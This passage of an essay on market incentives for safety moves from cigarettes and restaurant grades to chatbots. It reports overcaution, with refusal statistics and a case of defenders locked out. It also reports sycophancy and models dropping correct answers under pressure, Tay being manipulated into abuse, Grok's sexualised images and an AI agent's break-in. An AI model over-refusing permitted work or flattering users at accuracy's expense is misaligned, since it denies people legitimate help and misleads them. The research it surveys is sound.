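The researchers then ran a placebo test, applying the original statistical model to the rest of Southern California as if its counties had introduced grade cards in 1998, though none had changed its policy. The model produced an apparent benefit about as large as the one in Los Angeles. They also showed that the model constrained food-borne and other digestive illnesses to follow the same trend outside Los Angeles. When they relaxed that assumption and used Southern California as the comparison, the effect disappeared.

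In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that admissions fell relative to California as a whole. They acknowledge that the fall is not significant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggest that the cards may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That could explain some of the decline after January 1998, but cases had been falling in both counties since 1995. Egg producers' new safety measures, such as testing and vaccinating hens, are a likelier cause. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on scores and revenue, so the evidence still supports the claim that diners rewarded good grades and restaurants pursued them. It is unknown whether fewer people fell ill as a result.

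### Cigarettes: a demand for reassurance

Smokers had a much more urgent reason to want a safer product. Research in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and painting tobacco tar on the backs of mice gave them tumours. Many smokers quit, but most were addicted and could not or would not. Cigarette companies offered them filters, and later brands with names such as "Light" and "Ultra-Light". A machine smoked each brand under a protocol set by the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, to measure how much tar and nicotine it produced. The National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar* (2001) reports that tar readings fell by more than 60% in about fifty years.

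Unlike a person, the machine drew gently, at a fixed rate, and held the cigarette so that tiny holes in the paper around the filter stayed open. Air entered through the holes and diluted the smoke, but a smoker's lips or fingers could easily cover them. Smokers were also addicted to nicotine, and they took bigger or faster puffs, inhaled more deeply or smoked more cigarettes until they got enough of it. Researchers call this compensation. The ratio of tar to nicotine in the smoke is roughly fixed, so a smoker who got her usual dose of nicotine also got about her usual dose of tar.

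*Smoking cigarettes of low nicotine yield does not reduce nicotine intake*, a study of Japanese men, shows how large the effect can be. The study measured cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, in smokers' urine. Men who smoked cigarettes labelled as yielding 0.1 mg of nicotine had 535 units of cotinine, compared with 1,010 for men whose brands averaged 1.1 mg. If intake had been proportional to the labelled yields, the first group would have had about 92. Men whose brands averaged 0.5 mg had about three-quarters as much cotinine as the 1.1 mg group, although the labels implied a little under half.

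The companies had designed cigarettes to allow this. According to the National Cancer Institute, the companies found that smokers abandoned brands that really did deliver less nicotine, and so punished the one change that would have reduced their exposure. The companies instead developed what the institute calls elasticity of delivery, meaning that a cigarette delivered very little tar and nicotine in machine tests but as much as a smoker wanted when she smoked it. An internal document from 1968 distinguished a "health-image (health reassurance)" cigarette from one that would actually cause less disease. Engineers had ideas for making the second kind, such as filters that removed particular poisons and treatments that reduced carcinogens in the smoke. But a company that advertised a less harmful cigarette would have had to admit that its existing ones caused harm, which the industry denied.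 GM reportedly objected to Ford's campaign on similar grounds, that advertising a remedy draws attention to the danger.

Public health authorities made the same mistake as the smokers when they endorsed low-tar cigarettes in the 1960s, a time when it was reasonable to think that less tar meant less cancer. Australian packets listed machine-measured tar levels until 2006. *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco* (2024) credits the ventilation holes with keeping so-called low-tar brands palatable and popular there.

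Some studies found less lung cancer among people who smoked filtered or low-tar cigarettes. The National Cancer Institute takes these results seriously because researchers found them in several populations. But smokers who chose these brands tended to worry more about their health, and may have been more likely to quit later. Many of the studies also adjusted for the number of cigarettes smoked per day, which could hide the harm if people smoked more after switching to a lighter brand. The American Cancer Society followed two large groups more than twenty years apart. Smokers in the later group used cigarettes with much lower tar readings, yet their risk of lung cancer was higher, even after researchers allowed for how much and how long they had smoked. The institute concluded that fifty years of design changes had not reduced disease among smokers as a whole. The changes may have done harm,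 because companies aimed the new brands at people who were thinking of quitting, and many switched instead.

### Medical care: satisfied patients

Medical treatment is a standard example of a credence good, but patients can tell whether their doctor listened. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) examined whether patients who thought well of their doctors fared better. It used a national survey in which 51,946 American adults rated how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them. They also rated their care overall from 0 to 10. The study compared these answers with the care patients received the following year and, for 36,428 of them, with whether they died during an average follow-up of 3.9 years.

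The researchers divided the patients into four groups by satisfaction and adjusted for age, income, insurance, illness, earlier medical spending and other differences. Compared with the least satisfied quarter, the most satisfied had slightly lower odds of visiting an emergency department but 12% higher odds of being admitted to hospital, and their care cost 8.8% more. They were also 26% more likely to die during the follow-up, with a margin of error from 5% to 53%.

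Fenton and colleagues suggest that doctors sometimes please patients by agreeing to tests and treatments that have little benefit and carry some risk. They cite earlier research in which doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for new back pain. But their own survey did not record what patients had asked for or whether they got it. Four of its five questions were about communication, and a doctor can communicate well while refusing a scan.

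Confounding is a serious objection. People who are very ill may see their doctors more, depend on them and feel grateful to them, and they are also more likely to die. The researchers tried to rule this out by excluding patients who were in poor health and had three or more chronic diseases. The difference in deaths grew to 44%, when confounding by illness should have made it shrink, but survey answers don't fully measure how ill someone is. In a published response quoted in MetaFilter's *I can or can not get no satisfaction*, the doctor Brenda Sirovich raised the concern that the effect on deaths was far larger than the effects on anything more immediate. If unnecessary treatment were killing satisfied patients, one might expect a bigger difference in how much treatment they received.

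Other researchers have found the reverse. Glickman and colleagues reported in 2010 that hospitals with more satisfied heart-attack patients had lower heart-attack death rates. In 2013 Doyle, Lennox and Bell reviewed 55 studies and found that good patient experience generally went with safer and more effective care. These studies are also mostly observational, and many concern hospitals, where attentive staff may both please patients and notice when something is wrong. Satisfaction therefore seems informative about some kinds of care but misleading about others. It is probably least reliable when a patient wants something that will not help her. Fenton and colleagues note that even then, doctors can keep patients satisfied without granting their requests by addressing the underlying worry, though this takes longer.

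### Measures, and how AI differs

Buyers responded to what they could see, so sellers worked on that. How much safer people became depended on how closely what buyers saw was connected to the harm. A strong seat belt and a weak one looked the same in the showroom. A restaurant's letter grade reflected the state of its kitchen but not the salmonella in an egg. Tar readings were worse than no information for a smoker who would otherwise have quit. Leslie expected a similar problem with graded health plans, telling Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that the plans might change their behaviour to get the best grade even if the criteria were not ideal.

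A measure is especially likely to mislead when everyone who could correct it prefers the flattering result. Restaurant owners wanted an A, and inspectors apparently did not want to deny it over one point. Cigarette companies wanted low readings, and so did smokers, who also wanted the nicotine. Researchers exposed the errors by checking a second measure that nobody was trying to improve, such as cotinine in urine, laboratory reports of salmonella or the results of passenger-side crashes. People who review chatbots could do the same by testing them on questions that developers have not seen.

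A reviewer of AI products would have less time to test them than a crash tester or restaurant inspector has. A crash test remains valid until the manufacturer changes the car's design, and Los Angeles inspected its restaurants about twice a year. An AI product can change every week or, like Cursor's model, several times a day, so customers may be using a different system by the time the reviewer publishes her results. Rapid change also makes mistakes easier to undo. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update within days, while a weak seat belt stayed in a car until the driver replaced it.

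AI developers also train their products directly on customers' approval. Cigarette companies had to work out what smokers wanted and then design a filter to provide it, and millions of pages of their documents later showed what they knew. A model trained on hearts or thumbs-up clicks can learn to please people in ways that no employee thought of or wanted, as Meta's chatbot did with its goodbyes, so there may be no memo recording it. A doctor whose bonus depends on satisfaction scores can still refuse to order a useless scan because of her training and conscience. But a reward signal built only from patients' ratings would not penalize useless scans unless the developer added a penalty.

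## Why do chatbots stay polite and refuse obvious abuse?

A chatbot trained only on its users' ratings would probably refuse very little, since people rarely reward a chatbot that refuses them. Yet the best-known chatbots are courteous and decline to write racist jokes or explain how to build a bomb. One reason is that offensive output, unlike a credence quality, is easy to spot. Anyone can recognise a slur, and a screenshot can show it to millions of people who have never used the product. In the reputation formula, the monthly chance of discovery is close to 1, so even a small margin gives the seller a reason to prevent such output.

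Some of the people who see the screenshot have more leverage than the person who took it. Advertisers do not want their brands next to a slur. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website has to answer to its customers for what the chatbot writes. Apple and Google can remove a chatbot from the stores where most people get their phone apps. These companies worry about their public image, so they react to how an answer looks, whether or not anyone is likely to act on it.

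### Three bad launches

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot with a teenage persona, on Twitter. Its website promised that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Twitter users soon got it to post racist, sexist and xenophobic abuse, and Microsoft took it down within 24 hours. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised two days after the launch, as Vanian (2016) reports in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Lee wrote that Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. Microsoft's next English-language chatbot, Zo, steered away from politics and religion. Tay was a research project with no paying customers, so Microsoft was presumably protecting the reputation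 of the products it did sell.

Meta's Galactica lasted slightly longer. Meta had trained the language model on scientific papers and textbooks, and in November 2022 it invited the public to try using it to summarise research and write encyclopedia articles. Scientists posted examples of its fluent nonsense, such as a history of bears in space, and of prejudiced text it had written in an academic style. Meta withdrew the public demonstration within three days but left the model available for researchers to download. Two weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which became very popular even though it also invented facts and references. ChatGPT declined many offensive requests, and OpenAI did not present it as a scientific authority, which probably made its mistakes less embarrassing.

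Microsoft began a limited release of a chatbot for its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. Users soon shared conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. On 16 February *The New York Times* published a long exchange in which the chatbot said it loved the columnist Kevin Roose and urged him to leave his wife. The next day Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, explaining that long sessions could confuse the underlying model. Users complained, and within a week Microsoft raised the limit to six, then kept raising it over the following months. The cap prevented the long conversations that had made headlines without changing the model.

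Microsoft and Meta each acted within about ten days of launch, though no regulator had ordered them to. That was very fast compared with the years that buyers of seat belts or "light" cigarettes waited. But the companies were responding largely to embarrassment, and people who only read about a bad answer want something different from people whose requests the chatbot refuses.

### How users rate a refusal

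Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a program that separates ethical refusals from technical ones, such as having no access to live prices. Voters evidently disliked ethical refusals more than technical ones. Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Against ordinary answers, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time.

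Voters may have been right to reject many of these refusals. OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks text for harmful content, flagged only 30% of the prompts that models had refused on ethical grounds. The others included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals did somewhat better when the tool had flagged the prompt, winning 11% of comparisons instead of 7%, and they won 15% when the request concerned illegal activity. Even then, they lost more than twice as often as they won. Pasch's voters had chosen to test chatbots, and some were presumably trying to get a forbidden answer. People can also vote against refusals of their own requests and still want the chatbot to refuse requests from strangers.

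Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, uses two public collections of chat logs to estimate whether refusals make people leave, which votes do not show. A chatbot's output is partly random, so the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Kireyev compares how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer. Of the 13 combinations of model and users for which he had precise estimates, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven and had no clear effect in the other six.

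For one model, Koala-13b, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the difference shrank to 3 points once Kireyev compared similar prompts. People who make risky requests tend to leave early whatever answer they get. In another set of conversations, with GPT-3.5, refusals seemed if anything to keep people typing. Of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal, 78% repeated or escalated the refused request. A company that measured only engagement would count these messages as a success. Kireyev warns against applying his figures to consumer products, because the logs come from research sites popular with enthusiasts and most of the models are old. He also measures whether people continue a conversation, not whether they cancel a subscription.

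How a chatbot refuses strongly affects how users rate it. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, gave 480 people questions along with an innocent or malicious reason for asking. For example, a participant might request classic jokes either to put in a coffee-table book or to turn against a particular group. They then rated replies that ranged from a flat refusal to full help. People preferred full help whatever their assigned motive. Partial help, which gave general information without usable details, lowered ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Participants were only playing the malicious roles, so real wrongdoers might react differently.

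The partial help in this experiment was deliberately vague and did not mention that anything was missing. People found it more palatable than a refusal partly because it hid the refusal. As a result, someone with a legitimate question might not realise she needed to look elsewhere, and ratings would not reveal this problem. Openly explaining a refusal also makes it more acceptable, but the effect is smaller. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), explanations raised satisfaction with infrequent refusals from 1.23 to 1.91, but people still gave higher ratings to answers the AI had made up.

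Companies may not even train their models towards the kind of refusal users like best. Zheng and colleagues tested six reward models, which often ranked partial help below flat refusals.

### Refusing harmless requests

Researchers measure over-refusal by giving a model requests that are safe but look dangerous and counting how many it declines. An early test, XSTest, has 250 such prompts, including a programmer's question about how to "kill" a running program. A later one, OR-Bench, has 80,000. OR-Bench tested 32 models and found that those better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test of harmful requests alone, so a useful evaluation has to include harmless ones too.

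OpenAI changed its approach to refusals with GPT-5, released in August 2025. Its earlier models learned to judge the prompt and then either comply fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) argues that this works badly for dual-use requests, where the same information could serve a good or a bad purpose. The new training instead penalises answers that break OpenAI's safety rules, more heavily for worse violations. Among safe answers, it favours the most helpful, which may be a refusal that suggests a safe alternative.

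OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* illustrates the change with a request for the electrical specifications needed to set off fireworks from a distance. An older model, o3, treated the request as innocent and gave the figures. GPT-5 declined to give them but pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers. A licensed technician would have preferred o3's answer, but it would also have given a bomb-maker more help. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5 was safer and more helpful overall, and its unsafe answers were less severe. GPT-5's reply also stated what it was withholding, unlike the partial help in Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

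Over-refusal persisted in 2026, especially in biology. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 47 sets of three similar requests. In one set, the model had to plan the design of a protein that binds tightly to a target, which was an ordinary human protein in the first request, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the second and a bacterial toxin in the third. *RefusalBench* separately tested 15 requests that any responsible model should refuse. Each was for a procedure that would make something dangerous more harmful, with no medical or defensive purpose.

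| Model (May 2026) | Refusals of harmless research | Refusals of dual-use research | Refusals of clearly harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| GLM-5 | 0.4% | 8.9% | 73.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

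Weidener and colleagues score each model by subtracting its refusal rate for harmless research from its refusal rate for dual-use research. Grok 4.20 got the best score, 0.79. Opus 4.5 scored 0.67 and already refused every dual-use request. Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as much harmless research, so it scored only 0.23. The score assumes that models should refuse dual-use research, which is debatable because those requests also described legitimate projects. Still, a biologist designing a drug gained nothing from the extra refusals. GPT-5.5's results suggest that OpenAI's new training had not solved the problem in this field either.

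Over-refusal is now rare in everyday conversation, at least with Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic reported very low rates for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on requests about its usage rules, users' wellbeing and bias. The rates are higher where the company fears serious misuse. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that independent testers found about 8% of tasks given to Fable 5 went to an older model instead, mostly science questions. Another tester reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic reduced such errors in the later Fable 5.1 but said its automatic filters would continue to block some harmless cybersecurity work. On some cyber-related coding tests, Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but refused more harmless ones too.

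### When defenders sound like attackers

Cybersecurity is especially prone to over-refusal because people who stop attacks have to discuss them in detail. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from an American competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused or evaded 12.2% of them. The rate was 30.5% for requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% for the rest. For hardening a system against attack, one of the most purely defensive tasks in security, it reached 43.8%.

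The models refused students more often when they explained that they had permission. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned a defensive role or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed these explanations from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to treat claims of permission as a trick, since attackers use them too. This is a dilemma because a chatbot usually can't check whether the claim is true.

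Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran into this problem in July 2026 after an AI agent broke into its systems. OpenAI later traced the intrusion to its own models under test. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its team tried to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The team first sent the log to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they were full of real attack commands. Campbell and colleagues' students had no trouble with log analysis, perhaps because their requests contained few such commands.

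The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and running the model on the company's own computers kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) presented the episode as American safeguards getting in the way of a defence. Hugging Face's own account was more careful. It complained that no usage policy had bound the attacker while its own investigators were locked out, but wrote that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to have a suitable model of their own ready before an attack.

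A refusal by one company can therefore send a customer to another without preventing anything. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) finds a similar pattern in Arena votes. Proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often, which let weaker open-source models compete for risky requests. Security teams inconvenienced by refusals can benefit from having these alternatives, but would-be attackers can use them too.

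### Customers who wanted what the company refused

Replika is an app for chatting with an artificial companion, and many users had paid for romantic and erotic conversations. In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the app's maker, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Within days, the app's companions began rejecting sexual advances from users worldwide. Many users were distraught, and moderators of a Replika forum posted links to suicide-prevention services. In late March, Luka restored erotic chat, but only for people who had joined before February.

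The timing suggests that the regulator prompted the removal. But its order covered only Italy and concerned data and age checks, so it did not require Luka to change the app everywhere. The partial return was much more clearly a response to existing customers. Neither change clearly made the product safer for adults. Many of them had become attached to what Luka removed, and the sudden loss may have hurt some of the fragile people the regulator was worried about.

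Grok's images were a much clearer case of harm. Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. In late December 2025 many X users began replying to photographs of women, asking Grok to put them in bikinis or transparent clothes, and Grok posted the results in public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The images harmed the people in the photographs, while the customers got what they asked for.

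These images were as visible and easy to screenshot as anything Tay wrote, yet xAI was slow to stop them. On 9 January 2026 it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which restricted the abuse but left it available to anyone who paid. US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, and neither did. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation. On 14 January, the day California's attorney general also announced an investigation, X said it would stop all users, including subscribers, from using Grok to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothes. Reporters could still get such images from Grok afterwards.

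Governments seem to have forced the second change, since the first had left the feature available to paying customers. Musk had marketed Grok as less restricted than its rivals, so some of its users had presumably chosen it for that reason. Public disgust was enough to make Microsoft withdraw Tay, which was earning it no money, but it puts less pressure on a company whose customers like what disgusts other people.

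### What looks bad and what is dangerous

Users push companies to refuse less, while advertisers, business customers and the wider public push them to avoid answers that would look terrible in a screenshot. A company can satisfy both groups fairly well by refusing requests that look abusive and answering the rest. This also makes people safer when the requests are for slurs, threats or bomb-making instructions. But the chatbot may refuse a network defender's harmless question because it contains the word "payload", and it will still answer a dangerous request written in dull technical language.

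Weidener and colleagues' clearly harmful requests were of this second kind. Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Meta's Llama 3.3 each refused only one of 75 attempts. To most people, a screenshot of their answers would look like a page from a biology textbook, and the person asking would have no reason to complain. The models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI that refused every attempt were protecting people who would probably never learn of the danger. Their customers probably hadn't asked for this protection, and many of Anthropic's and OpenAI's customers in biology had ordinary research requests refused as a result.

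## Do users prefer an AI that agrees with them?

Users notice a refusal at once, but they may never realize that a chatbot has agreed with them too readily. If they enjoy the agreement, their ratings and repeat visits will encourage the company to provide more of it. Experiments published in 2026 reached conflicting conclusions about how much people enjoy it, partly because researchers compared sycophantic AI with different alternatives. Some used an AI that told people they were wrong, while others used an impartial AI or an ordinary chatbot.

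### How much chatbots already agree

In *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 AI models had affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The figure is in percentage points, though the wording suggests a relative increase. On 3,027 requests for everyday advice, human replies that took a clear side approved of the asker's actions 39% of the time, so a relative increase of 49% would put the models at 58%. The models' actual rates, given in an appendix to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, ranged from 77% to 94% and averaged 87%. The models therefore approved more than twice as often as people did, a gap of about 48 percentage points.

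The headline figure of 49 seems to be the average of that 48 and two other results. One comes from 2,000 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the human approval rate was zero by design. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The other result comes from 6,560 statements describing deception, lawbreaking or other harmful behaviour. The models approved 47% of them, but there is no human figure for comparison.

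All the percentages for everyday advice exclude replies that took no clear side, which were the majority for every model. When those replies are included, GPT-5 explicitly approved in 39% of its replies, compared with 12% for people, and two of the smaller models approved no more often than people did. The models do lean towards the user, but how much depends a good deal on whether these replies are counted.

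Later models also tend to favour the user's view. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 standard messages to 54 models from eight companies. Each message described a decision and said which way the user was leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but this tendency did not increase significantly among models released since 2024. It rose slightly, at a rate that would take about ten years to make models as sycophantic as the version the researchers had deliberately made more sycophantic. If competition for users were steadily pushing companies towards more flattery, we would expect a clearer rise, at least for the kinds of decisions in these messages.

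### When the alternative is disapproval

In their most realistic experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict, such as upsetting a sibling by not inviting them to a party, and to discuss it with an AI for eight rounds. The researchers told one version of GPT-4o to view the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to view them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They told both to be polite and empathetic.

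On seven-point scales, people who got the approving version rated its quality 0.46 points (9%) higher and their likelihood of using it again 0.61 points (13%) higher. They also trusted it more. But afterwards they were more convinced that they had been right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends.

The results were similar when another 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single written reply. For half of them, the researchers also made some replies warm and chatty and others neutral. Agreement significantly affected people's ratings of quality and their wish to return, but tone did not. In the other half, some participants were told that a person had written the reply. They rated it more highly than those who thought an AI had written it, but both groups preferred replies that agreed with them.

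The weak point of these experiments is that they compared the approving AI with one told to condemn whatever the user had done, and hardly anyone uses a chatbot like that. In the live experiment, the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts in which either side might have a reasonable case, so people who rated the disapproving AI lower may have been objecting, quite fairly, to a one-sided judgement. The approving AI was one-sided too, but when the researchers gave the same conversations to GPT-4o and GPT-5, those models endorsed users at about the same rate. People were in effect comparing something close to an ordinary chatbot with a hostile one. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

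### When the alternative is impartial

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, built neutral, sycophantic and challenging versions of an AI. For the neutral version, they had GPT-4o answer without taking a stance, then used a second step to remove any remaining validating language. The challenging version questioned the user's views and offered counterarguments.

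In one of the five studies, 500 people described a personal situation and had a short conversation about it with each of three versions of an AI: sycophantic, neutral and challenging. The versions were unlabeled and appeared in random order. Participants then picked the one they would most want to continue talking to. The sycophantic version received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. The rest were split fairly evenly between the other two.

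People who picked the sycophantic AI were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. In a separate study of 391 people, those who talked to the sycophantic AI rated it higher than the neutral one for care and validation, but about the same for practical advice and new perspectives. The higher "quality" ratings in Cheng and colleagues' experiments are therefore harder to interpret, because people may count feeling understood as part of an answer's quality.

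Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks to see whether the appeal of a sycophantic AI would fade. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it, on subjects such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do some harm. People felt more understood by the sycophantic AI than by the neutral one from the beginning, and the difference grew. They also consistently found it more helpful, but it did not improve their mood over the three weeks any more than the other versions did.

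The sycophantic AI also had some downsides outside the conversations. By the end of the study, its users were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to their friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real social lives, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral AI, though they spent about as much time with other people. These effects are small. The study can't show whether a sycophantic AI improves retention, because participants were paid to come back. About 84% of participants who used an AI completed all 12 conversations, with no significant difference between the versions.

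### When the alternative is an ordinary chatbot

The experiments so far compare a lot of agreement with little or none. But a company deciding whether to make its chatbot more flattering needs to know whether users want more flattery than they probably already get.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline version had no special instructions. The "objective" version had instructions to be respectful, judge claims on their merits, and hold its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change. The other two had instructions to be sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly.

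The four versions of the chatbot were about equally accurate on ordinary factual questions. Naveed and Fain then had a simulated user repeatedly push each version towards a wrong answer. The objective version finished with 82% of its answers correct, the baseline 60%, the mildly sycophantic version 45% and the strongly sycophantic version 9%. The baseline, an ordinary chatbot, therefore scored well below what it was capable of because it gave up correct answers when the user objected.

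The researchers next assigned each of 200 people to one version and had them discuss three proposals, including a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. On five-point scales, the objective AI averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. The objective AI also averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline on any of these measures.

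This doesn't quite show that people dislike accuracy. Participants were discussing opinions, so they had no chance to see the objective AI get a fact right where another version would have given in to the user. The instructions also changed both the AI's manner and how much it agreed, so people may have minded bluntness more than disagreement. Cheng and colleagues' finding about tone is some evidence against that explanation, although their participants were reading about an imaginary conflict.

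Another 198 people used the same four versions to get feedback on emails they had drafted, such as a complaint to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones. Those with the objective AI added about 15 words to their drafts on average, compared with 7 to 9 for the other groups. Their final emails were no better or worse, so on a task this easy, choosing the more pleasant assistant would not have hurt the result.

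### When people had decisions to make

Conlon and Schwardmann provide the strongest evidence that users do not want ever more agreement. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, many with real money at stake. The decisions included estimating a tax bill, dividing money between a savings account and shares, and choosing how much of $3 to send to a stranger. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning, then either made their choice or spent about three minutes talking it over with an AI.

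The baseline AI had instructions to behave like a typical consumer chatbot. A second version had one extra instruction, to help people feel confident in their leaning and the reasons they gave for it. In the baseline version, 62% of the considerations the AI raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% in the second version. The second version was also more flattering on each of the 30 tasks.

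Participants liked the more sycophantic version slightly less. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, though this difference is only weakly significant. For 1% of participants, one of these requests determined which chatbot they got later, so participants had some reason to answer honestly. These differences are tiny, and moving from GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5.2 improved all three measures by about three times as much. This suggests that a company with limited engineering time would please these users more by making its model more capable than by adjusting its sycophancy.

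The baseline AI also brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Without a chat, their final choices were about one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) apart. After a chat with the baseline AI, the gap was about a fifth smaller. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers for a prediction, and 82% expected the gap to widen. The extra sycophancy removed nearly all of this moderating effect, but it did not push people further apart than they would have been with no AI.

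Conlon and Schwardmann think the baseline AI moderated people's choices because it gave them useful information as well as agreeing with them. For example, one participant was leaning towards signing up for more paid work counting digits in tables. The AI agreed that this could raise the participant's earnings, then warned that repetitive work often takes longer than people expect. Someone who already likes an idea has probably thought of the points in its favour, so the AI's few points against it may influence them more. People also made smaller errors on tasks with a correct answer after using the baseline AI, which fits this explanation.

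People also did not seek out the AI where it would have hardened their views most. Before each decision, participants said whether they would rather discuss that decision or a later one with an AI. They were more interested in help with complex tasks and tasks that had correct answers, and less interested in help with moral ones. Participants who used AI at least weekly in their own lives moderated their choices more than the others did. This is mildly reassuring, because companies hear most from heavy users.

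### How the results fit together

The table orders the comparisons roughly from the least agreeable alternative to the most.

| Researchers | Less agreeable AI | More agreeable AI | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Condemns the user's actions | Approves about as often as GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Real personal conflicts | More agreeable AI ahead by 0.46 of 7 points on quality |
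| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral or challenging | Affirms the user's views | Personal situations | 54.6% chose the more agreeable AI out of three |
| Naveed and Fain | Objective | Baseline | Public policy | Baseline ahead by 0.64 of 5 points on satisfaction, after adjustment |
| Naveed and Fain | Baseline | Mildly or strongly sycophantic | Public policy | No significant difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Baseline | More sycophantic | 30 decisions, many for money | Baseline ahead by 0.07 of 5 points on usefulness |

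The clerk who wants to sell houseplants may well prefer praise to a scolding, and she may also prefer it to a neutral list of pros and cons. But she has little use for more encouragement if her chatbot is already encouraging, which is consistent with those preferences.

Whether users prefer agreement probably also depends on the subject. People who discuss a quarrel are partly asking whether they are decent people, and the answer may please or hurt them whether or not it is accurate. An investment or a tax estimate is less personal, and a wrong answer can cost money. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects where people's identity or self-regard is at stake, and cite work by Cheng and colleagues as suggestive evidence.

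Many of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also had a financial reason to value information, because they earned more for better decisions. They could also earn a bonus for being engaged and staying on topic. Nobody in the other experiments lost anything by accepting bad advice. Many real conversations with chatbots fall in between, because bad advice harms the user, but the user finds out much later, if at all.

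The choice of comparison AI may also affect how much harm a study measures. In an additional study of 1,099 people by Ibrahim and colleagues, a single conversation with their sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other party in a conflict more than a conversation with the neutral AI did. Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic AI with a disapproving AI, so some of the difference they found in people's sense of being right may have arisen because the disapproving AI lowered it. The two teams asked different questions, so this remains a guess.

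### Does approval peak near the current level?

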